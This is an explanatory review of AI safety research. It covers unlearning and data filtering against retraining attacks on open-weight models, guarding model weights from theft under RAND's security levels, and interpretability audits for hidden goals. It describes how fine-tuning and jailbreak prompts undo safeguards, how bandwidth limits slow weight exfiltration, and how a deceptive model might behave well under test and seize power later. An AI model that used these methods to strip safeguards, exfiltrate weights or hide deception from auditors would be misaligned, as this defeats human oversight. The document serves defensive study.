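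If retraining recovers a fact, that is strong evidence that the fact was only hidden. If it doesn't, the fact may still be there, because a different kind of retraining might reveal it. Other work from 2024 and later also indicates that unlearned facts can be hidden rather than removed. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) reports that light retraining reversed several common methods. The title of an analysis of RMU states its conclusion: *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (May 2026) lists the recovery of unlearned knowledge among the field's known problems.

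Two reviews questioned the goal as well as the methods. In 2024 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues argued that a model may still produce information after it has been removed, because models can infer things they were never taught. In 2025 Fazl Barez and colleagues pointed out that much dangerous knowledge is also useful, and that a model may combine harmless facts into something harmful. Both reviews concluded that unlearning could not be a general solution. This is a serious objection for weapons, because deleting every fact that could contribute to an attack would also delete much of biology.

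### Training models to resist tampering

In August 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method meant to keep the knowledge hidden even when an attacker retrains the model. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates such an attack, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacker gains as little as possible. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), they called TAR the first method to withstand the demanding tests they had set, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was "tractable".

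The claim was limited to their own tests, and TAR did worse in tests by others. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues examined TAR later in 2024, and Che and colleagues did so in 2025. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both groups found that TAR resisted retraining poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. They also found that attackers could consistently undo existing techniques of this kind within several hundred training steps.

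Some of the later defences were designed to withstand retraining but were vulnerable to attacks that don't require it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, showed that well-known attacks of this kind raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Unlearning in late 2026

The most thorough recent test came from Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models and so has a commercial reason to want unlearning to work. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, looked for a method that would remove an ability from a trained model, survive tampering and leave related skills intact. They tested on harmless subjects, such as geography and the programming language Perl, in place of weapons knowledge, and none of the methods they tried met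 all three requirements.

In one experiment, a model refused all 159 questions like "What is the capital of Canada?" But when researchers showed it candidate answers one at a time and asked for a yes or no, it picked the true answer about 91% of the time when that answer was on the list, compared with 96% for the unaltered model. The candidates came from a smaller model whose most frequent answer was right for 85% of the facts, which weakens this evidence. The pattern was clearer with RMU: the strongest edits made the model much worse at completing statements of fact, but it still identified every true answer when asked for a yes or no.

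Removing a skill was harder to control than removing facts. When Proud and Fram used RMU on all 36 layers of a model to remove its ability to write Perl, the share of problems it solved fell slowly at first, then dropped from 46% to 11% within six training steps. A drop this sudden makes it hard to stop before other programming skills suffer. When they edited a single layer, the decline was gradual, with a clear stopping point in all five attempts, but training on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance every time.

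Unlearning can partly disappear when a developer saves the model. Training software usually stores each weight with more digits than the released file does. Near a weight of 0.0123, the values that the released format can store are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than 0.00003, or about a quarter of one percent. In early runs with two gentle unlearning methods, the measured effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than during training. A developer who tests only the version in training could therefore report more unlearning than the released model has.

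Proud and Fram concluded that unlearning a finished model "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". They did not test real weapons knowledge, and their models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result could be different for the largest models. Much of the field uses even older and weaker models. For example, *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) uses Zephyr-7B, which dates from 2023.

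### Filtering the data before training

Since removing dangerous knowledge from a model is so difficult, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. In 2024, Li and colleagues objected that users could add the knowledge back by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger called it "impractical" to filter the enormous training datasets and retrain.

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested the idea in 2025 by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. In their full filter, a simple program first checks documents against a list of technical terms related to biological threats, and passes about 91% of them without further checks. A small language model then reads the rest and decides which to exclude. Because it reads so few documents, it used only about 0.83% as much computation as the training.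 By a common rule of thumb, training took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations (6 × 6.9 × 10^9 parameters × 5.5 × 10^11 training tokens), and the second stage added about 2 × 10^20.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on the biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated text quickly weakened the other safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

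O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone with the equipment for a short attack could run a longer one for little extra money. They expected good data to be the bigger obstacle, because an attacker has to find or write accurate text on a subject few people understand. Nobody has measured how much of an obstacle this is.

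The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might, and more thorough filtering can't fix this. Adding a second safeguard after training helped, but no combination stopped every attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage needs the model less. Filtering appears to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

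Rathi and Radford made filtering more precise in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise useful text.

### Suppression, distillation and removable parts

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use the documents that a filter removes from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data, their software takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

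| Method, in a model with about 1 billion parameters | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual words | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The advantage over plain filtering grew with model size, from a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters to a factor of 20 at 1 billion. If this trend continues, suppression could be very useful in large models, but nobody has published a test at that scale. And 2.09 million tokens is still very little, since the model's original training used about 20 billion, nearly ten thousand times as many.

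The table seems to contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of retraining, but the two groups used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much retraining a filtered model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, which mostly requires familiarity with the vocabulary and style of a broad field. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialist questions whose answers appear in few documents. Resistance to retraining therefore probably depends heavily on the subject and the test, so a figure for one subject is a poor guide to another.

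Distillation can come closer to removing the knowledge that unlearning only hides. A developer applies unlearning to a model, then trains a new model from scratch to imitate its outputs. The knowledge hidden in the first model's weights rarely shows in its outputs, so little of it should pass to the second. Lee and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can match the robustness of training on harmless data alone, but they used models of at most 500 million parameters and retraining attacks of up to 500 steps. The developer also has to pay for a second training run.

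Developers could also train a model so that knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in one part of the network, which they could then delete. Proud and Fram plan to test this, after four methods for finding the relevant parts of finished models gave no clear benefit over untargeted edits. They suspect that ordinary training scatters related ideas across shared parameters, and that developers therefore have to separate them from the start. With a removable part, one training run could produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) lists this as an advantage over filtering the training data, which produces only the reduced model.

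### Use in released models

Data filtering is more widely used than unlearning. Most leading AI companies use at least a basic form of it for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several had publicly mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

Developers of biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of prose, have been more specific. Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open's developers excluded a large set of viral proteins.

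Outsiders can't easily judge how much protection these measures give. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, leading open-weight developers had published nothing by mid-2025 to suggest that they carefully tested how dangerous their models become when someone removes the safeguards.

Wider use of filtering would also carry a political risk. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same tools can remove historical events or viewpoints from a model. A keyword list is enough to suppress a particular event, and better language models are making it easier to filter out whole viewpoints. Users would find such gaps hard to notice because a model's answers don't reveal what its developer left out.

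### Scoring the unlearning claims

| Early claim | Hiding the knowledge | Removing the knowledge | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model can forget Harry Potter (Eldan and Russinovich) | Borne out for direct questions in English | Refuted | Refuted: a question in Russian was enough | Refuted |
| RMU removes hazardous knowledge (Li and colleagues; Center for AI Safety) | Borne out on the standard test | Refuted | Still open | Refuted, as Li and colleagues had warned |
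| TAR protects a model against tampering (Tamirisa and colleagues) | Borne out in their own tests | Not claimed | True of a different question: users can't alter the weights | Refuted by later tests |

The Center for AI Safety's statement that jailbreaking fails against RMU is wrong, because Deeb and Roger report that people later got past it with prompts written by hand. But RMU withstood many automated attacks, and a company hosting a model could use it alongside other safeguards. None of these tests measured whether RMU would add much to a good misuse classifier.

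Deeb and Roger's remark that filtering was impractical is wrong for a model that a developer has yet to train, since filtering added less than 1% to the computation. It holds for a model that already exists, because the developer would have to repeat the whole training run.

The TAR paper's broader claim, that progress on tamper resistance was tractable, has held up better than TAR itself. Within a year, filtering had enabled models to withstand more than ten times as much retraining. That progress came from changing the training data, however, and it does nothing for open-weight models already downloaded.

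## Protecting model weights from theft

The safeguards on a hosted model work only while nobody else has a copy of the weights. Anyone who steals the weights can use the model as freely as if it were open-weight, and the company can't see or stop that use.

In 2024, RAND judged that AI companies could not yet protect their model weights from the most capable states. Anthropic cited this judgement in February 2026, when it turned its promise to protect its weights against state attackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. Six months later, RAND published a design for a data centre that it said could provide such protection with existing technology. The two judgements are compatible because the first was mainly about models that serve customers over the internet, while the new design is for an isolated site with very limited connections.

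### What a thief would gain

Training a leading model requires spending heavily on chips, data and research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited estimates of $78 million in training costs for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model, which the report put at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, or less than $5 for about 750,000 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), but may be able to work it out from the weights. Companies also find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights.

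Stolen weights can also help someone evade a model. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an interview with two of RAND's authors, gives the example of criminals who steal a fraud-detection model to learn how to get past it.

Weights are easier to guard than ideas because they form a huge file that few people need to read directly. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that an employee can reveal a valuable training method in a short conversation. A company could therefore lose much of its lead even if it protected its weights perfectly.

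### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and officials from national security agencies. It listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get closer to the weights, and had the experts rate how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each one against an average technology company. The vectors range from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the vectors were probably feasible only for states.

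Each security level describes a system that should stop one class of attacker and all the weaker ones.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
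| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | A hardware limit on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage, eight independent layers |

A security layer counts as independent only if it should still hold when all the others have failed. States may know of many unreported software flaws, so RAND assumed that some layers would fail.

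The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ mostly in the attacker's effort. The states and agencies in the SL4 class can carry out more than 100 operations a year, while an SL5 attacker commits about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion to a single target.

Insiders are a danger even when all of them are loyal to the company. RAND notes that a spy can use a cover story chosen to suit the target. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast, for example, might help a stranger who claims to want to slow it down. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights. Some of its experts thought that any access to the weights had to be cut to a few dozen people or fewer, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

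### What RAND meant by "currently not possible"

RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that implementing all its measures would probably require "assistance from the national security community". In the same report, it said it believed that "off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles" could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

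The main thing missing was the sealed hardware device RAND wanted, which would hold the weights and answer requests but could not output the weights, whatever its operator told it to do. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites already protect their secret keys in a similar way, but RAND knew of no such device for AI models. RAND deliberately left out measures that would require new science, so its "not possible" described engineering that nobody had done yet, rather than a proven impossibility like those for watermarks.

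In its summary, RAND (2024) estimated that developing and installing the critical measures against the most capable attackers might take "significant time (e.g., five years)", or until about 2029 if work had started at once. The summary gives no separate timescale for SL4, but one of its examples of slow work is a physical limit on outgoing data, which SL4 also requires. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4 but that a more specialised service might.

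The experts disagreed far more about the top security levels than the lower ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's sentence on SL5 is therefore its own summary of conflicting expert views.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

One defence takes advantage of the size of the file. If the weights take up S bytes and the connection to the outside world carries R bits per second, copying them out takes at least

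t = 8S / R seconds

A 2-terabyte file is 1.6 × 10^13 bits. At 1 gigabit per second, stealing it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so the theft could finish overnight. At 10 megabits per second it takes about 18.5 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Legitimate use needs far less capacity because text is small. At about four characters per token, 10 megabits per second can carry roughly 300,000 tokens per second.

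A thief may not need all of a model's wethe file that stores its weights. Models often still work well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, and part of a model may be useful on its own. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of the file.

| Limit on outgoing data | Whole file (2 TB) | Useful part (200 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
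| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 25 kilobits per second | 20 years | 2 years |

The last row is close to what RAND suggests for SL4, a yearly limit of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights. It would be very hard to steal a model at that speed, but by the same estimate of four characters per token, 25 kilobits per second carries only about 800 tokens per second. That is far too little for a popular chatbot if the limit applies to a whole data centre. A company could instead give each small group of machines its own limit, but a thief who controlled several groups could then take a different part of the weights from each.

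This trade-off helps explain why RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Either view can be reasonable, depending on how much text has to leave the data center.

The limit on outgoing data also has to be in hardware, such as a cable that can't carry more, because an intruder who controls the software could lift a software limit. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. RAND also warned that the approach might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous, since a small file can be sent out quickly at any practical transfer speed.

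### Anthropic's security promises

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) promised safeguards against both weight theft and misuse. It described the next safety level in detail but left later levels mostly undefined. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 14 May 2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate security.

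Later that month Anthropic activated its third-level standard, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model needed this standard, though it had not established that it did. The security half of ASL-3 is meant to protect weights from thieves who don't work for a state, and its controls include limits on outgoing data. In its report on the measures, Anthropic wrote that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

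Outsiders can't check how secure a company's weights are, because companies keep the details secret. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the head of a group working towards SL5 estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. This was an informed guess, but it fits Anthropic's description of its own defences.

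The February 2026 revision, version 3.0, changed what Anthropic promised for more dangerous models. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once AI could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to more kinds of misuse. It also recommends SL4 for AI that can do the work of whole research teams, but its own plan for securing weights at that level is to research stronger methods.

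To support changing SL4 from a requirement to a recommendation, Anthropic quoted RAND's statement about SL5. RAND never called SL4 impossible. Anthropic quoted the statement only to illustrate how hard the higher levels might be, and RAND does describe SL4 as very demanding, with about 100 security staff and large sacrifices in productivity. But someone who read only Anthropic's announcement could easily conclude that RAND had ruled out SL4.

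The collective action problem gives Anthropic a stronger argument. A spy who can't break into one company can try a rival with a similar model, so expensive security at a single company may protect the public very little. That company's research would still slow down just as much.

### GovAI's objections and partial approval

GovAI's analysis describes a first reaction to version 3.0 that was "rather negative". The concerns were that a company without a promise to pause is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and that other developers would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. The analysis also says that Anthropic could have committed to more, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, and that it should be pushing harder for regulation if only regulation can solve the collective action problem.

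They came to see the policy more favorably as they studied it, partly because the old promise had been weaker than it looked. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. They had also never thought a pause was likely. They preferred a company that was honest about its limits to one that retained commitments it would not follow. They also welcomed Anthropic's new risk reports and public goals, although the company will mostly grade itself on these.

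GovAI also approved of Anthropic's new promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. The promise probably matters less for weight security than for other safeguards, because it applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence of what the competitor has done, and companies rarely show one another how they guard their weights.

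### SL5 as an engineering project

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5, RAND's top security level, by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is dated March 2026 and was released more widely in May. The draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because a company that waits to order them until it needs SL5 will be too late. Its acknowledgements list security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI among the contributors.

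In the draft, a company trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves, which run only software that the company has tested and digitally signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave. To use less of that capacity, the company can send out a model's answers without the long reasoning that produced them.

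The Task Force has in mind a company close to automating AI research. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could afford to take the model off the internet. Doing so would remove the condition RAND had found hardest to meet.

Several problems remain, and some go beyond ordinary engineering. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor to keep other software out of their memory, and that the makers of commercial AI chips don't try to defend them against physical attack. Private companies may not be able to vet their employees well enough without government help. Large amounts of data would have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Nobody yet has a reliable way to screen incoming data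 for hidden attacks, and the draft says that finding one will take research breakthroughs.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a narrower system that would run trained models but not train new ones. The design divides the site into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. RAND also proposes formal verification for the most critical components. It says that such centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies".

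RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, since limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other uses. It also recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes, so "today" refers to the state of the technology rather than to finished centres that can be ordered.

Some advocates want the government to help. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings. Nevo was also the lead author of the 2024 RAND report that called SL5 "currently not possible", and regards it as a goal that needs money and time.

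### Could a company hold out for two years?

Some supporters of SL5 define success as an 80–90% chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years. Sceptics with experience of high-security work reply that no company could reach even 80% while still using the model, whether it followed RAND's list or any other. They also expect companies to resist the isolation and supply-chain rules, adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent.

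The sceptics have some historical support. RAND lists American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme among the organisations that suffered serious breaches despite heavy spending on security. These organisations also had legal powers and vetting that no AI company has. But many famous breaches involved sabotage or the theft of documents, which require moving much less data than stealing a model's weights. Limiting the bandwidth of a physical connection therefore helps protect a 2-terabyte file of weights, but not a short secret document.

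Even an 80% chance of preventing theft would be modest protection. If five companies had similar models and each independently had that chance, the probability that all five would prevent theft would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. This is another reason to think of security against state attackers as a problem for the whole industry.

RAND's definition doesn't settle the dispute because it doesn't specify a probability. An SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. Two experts could agree on how likely a particular site was to withstand such operations and still disagree about whether it had reached SL5.

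### Known leaks, and why silence is weak evidence

No theft of a leading company's closed weights seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026. RAND cited reports of earlier leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, and considered at least one of the two among the best models of its day.

Two incidents involving Anthropic in 2026 came close to weight theft, but neither report involves stolen weights. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a packaging error through which Anthropic released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, a programming tool that uses the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in April outsiders gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release, by guessing where it was located. Such access lets people send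 requests to a model but doesn't give them the file containing its weights.

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities through its answers, a method called distillation. In February Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through some 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Express Tribune's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026). In September three US agencies warned of similar campaigns by six companies based in China, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND counts such distillation among its 38 attack vectors. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but storing the weights in isolation doesn't prevent copying, because the copier needs only the answers the company sells.

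The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that model weights are safe from theft by states. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Victims may not notice less skilled intruders either. When Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during security tests, two said they had not detected it, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

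How much silence tells us depends on who the thief would be. Suppose that we start with a 30% suspicion that a state has stolen a certain model, and that such a theft would have a 10% chance of becoming public. After a period of silence, the probability of theft is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 28%

which is hardly lower than before. Criminals or activists would be more likely to sell the weights or post them online. If their thefts had an 80% chance of becoming public, the same silence would lower the suspicion from 30% to about 8%. The quiet record of 2025 and 2026 is therefore fairly encouraging about the attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop, but says almost nothing about SL5.

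### Scoring the weight-security claims

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Anthropic can put its third-level security in place | Borne out, by its own account; still open whether skilled criminals could beat it |
| SL5 is "currently not possible" (RAND, 2024) | Borne out for models that serve the public online; still open for isolated sites |
| The same statement, as evidence about Anthropic's next level | True of a different question: the next level was roughly SL4 |
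| Companies can have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 (SL5 Task Force) | Still open |
| Secure inference data centres can be built with proven technology (RAND, 2026) | Still open until somebody builds and attacks one |
| No company could hold off a top-priority state effort for two years | Still open, and a successful theft might never become public |

RAND's 2024 statement included the word "currently", so it applied only to the chips, buildings and methods of mid-2024. RAND published it partly to persuade people to start replacing them. Anthropic repeated the statement about 20 months later without saying whether anything had changed. By then the Task Force had been working on the problem for almost a year, and RAND's new design came six months later.

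A claim that SL5 is possible would also need a date, because attackers are getting better tools too, including AI models that can break into real organisations. A data centre that could stop a top-priority operation in 2026 might not stop one in 2029.

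## Auditing models by looking inside them

Guarding a model's weights keeps outsiders from misusing it, but doesn't help if the model itself has harmful tendencies. Developers look for these tendencies with alignment audits, which are structured searches for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour. Most audits study what a model writes and does. Interpretability researchers want to add evidence from inside the model by studying the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

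By December 2026, Anthropic was reporting evidence from models' internals when it released new models, and auditors had used such evidence to help expose a goal that researchers had hidden in a test model. But in a comparison of auditing tools across 56 test models, the tools that performed best used only the models' outputs. No method can yet show that a model has no hidden flaws.

### Why outputs may not be enough

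A model that can detect a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared questioning a model about its honesty to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. He hopes that auditors will eventually give each new model a "brain scan" that is likely to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. The idea is that a model's internal computations would be much harder for it to fake than its answers.

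People who argue about whether this can work often have different standards in mind:

- Finding a planted flaw: researchers train a fault into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to name it.
- Finding an unknown flaw: auditors discover a fault that nobody put there on purpose.
- Adding evidence: internal data help auditors confirm or explain something they saw in the model's behaviour.
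- Certifying: auditors show that the model has no serious flaw.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for each token.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a probe to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. They began with 4,046 training prompts, each labelled harmful or harmless. To make the task harder, they added jailbreak text to some harmful prompts. They also made some dangerous-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in them.

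They then ran every prompt through Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, and recorded the activations at layer 20. A prompt has many tokens, so they took the highest value that each activation reached anywhere in the prompt. This gave one list of numbers, h, per prompt. The probe turns the list into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w·h + b

Here w contains one weight for each activation, w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for harmful prompts and close to 0 for harmless ones. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 1.5 and 2, and b was −1. A prompt with activations of 2 and −0.5 would have s = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the probe would give it a 73% chance of being harmful. A prompt with activations of 0.2 and 0.1 would get 38%.

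Finally, they tested the probe on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in its training data. The probe was almost perfect and took very little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway and the probe only adds them up.

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what its builders thought to look for. It may also learn a shortcut. In the original data, harmful and harmless prompts differed in minor formatting details, such as whether they ended in brackets, and Smith and colleagues had to remove these differences so that a probe couldn't rely on them.

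### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A sparse autoencoder is meant to work without labelled examples. Models store more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron usually responds to a jumble of unrelated things, a problem known as superposition. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

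Each d is a direction and each f is its strength, which is zero for almost every feature at any moment. People or another AI model then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic found one feature that represents hedging or hesitating, and another that represents music expressing discontent. According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If that estimate is right, the company had found at most about 3% of them.

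Steering changes activations instead of only reading them. Researchers can record a model's activations on honest and dishonest answers, compute the average difference, and add it to the activations while the model writes. An auditor might use this to push a model towards admitting something. Steering can also amplify a single feature. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

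### The hope of reverse engineering, and Segerie's case against it

Early work on image models encouraged researchers to think they could take a network apart and understand it. Between 2014 and 2020 they found neurons that detect wheels and a neuron that detects cars by the wheels underneath. Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, led much of this work. Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once listed 20 ways such research might make AI safer. He thought it plausible that researchers could detect deception with "just the ability to look at random bits of the model".

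Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) rejected most of the list in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which includes a section headed "Auditing deception with interp is out of reach". He argued that a feature is neither good nor bad in itself. If part of a network responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a gun. He also argued that dangerous properties such as skill at hacking belong to the whole system, so a complete list of harmless-looking parts would not show that the model is harmless.

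Segerie also used the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's point that a deceptive model need not be thinking about its deception while auditors watch, just as a factory cleaning robot needs no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model might seize power if it got the chance, without having made a plan beforehand that auditors could find.

The state of the science in 2023 supported Segerie. After four refinements, researchers' explanation of one mechanism in a tiny two-layer model still accounted for only 86% of the model's performance on the relevant task. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception. Segerie put the field at level two. He expected that if a company ever discovered deception in a model, it would probably do so with ordinary prompts.

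In the comments on the essay, Richard Ngo objected that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before anyone understood it. He thought much of the essay had the form "I don't see how X", which is weak evidence about future research. His objection is a fair reply to a claim that something will never work, but it is not a reason to expect success by a particular date. Segerie later wrote that some of his claims had become incorrect, and that sparse autoencoders in particular had made him more hopeful.

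### Disappointing results for sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's researchers became less hopeful about the same tool. Smith and colleagues built their probe as a baseline for a 2025 test of sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that if the autoencoders' features are close to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of them should handle unfamiliar prompts better than one that uses every activation.

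The opposite happened. A classifier based on a single feature failed even on its training data. One based on about 20 features handled familiar kinds of prompts but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on new ones. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder loses information relevant to harmful intent.

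The features did help reveal the formatting differences in the training data. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study presented at the ICML machine learning conference, found that simple methods could spot such faults about as well. It also found no way to consistently improve the results of standard methods by adding autoencoders.

Smith and colleagues gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, saying autoencoders were unlikely to be a "game-changer". They kept autoencoders for exploratory work, such as finding the cause of a strange failure. Several other groups had reported weak results on different tasks, which gave the decision more support than one test of harmful intent would have alone.

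### Amodei's goal and Nanda's doubts

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. The bet is a forecast, while the 2027 date is a company target and may not be what Amodei thought most likely. The news headline *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) suggests a far more complete understanding than detecting most problems.

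Nanda (2025) replied in May with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He had once believed that interpretability offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one. He now thought that people who believed this were applying a double standard, because they rightly pointed out that outputs can mislead but overlooked equally deep problems with internal evidence. The tools make errors, superposition mixes concepts together, and an auditor who finds no sign of deception can't easily tell whether there was none or the search missed it.

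One commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid this last problem by running only the part they understood. Another replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model that they address. A stronger objection is that companies train their models heavily to sound friendly, so the outputs of real products may be more misleading than those of research models, which would make internal evidence more valuable.

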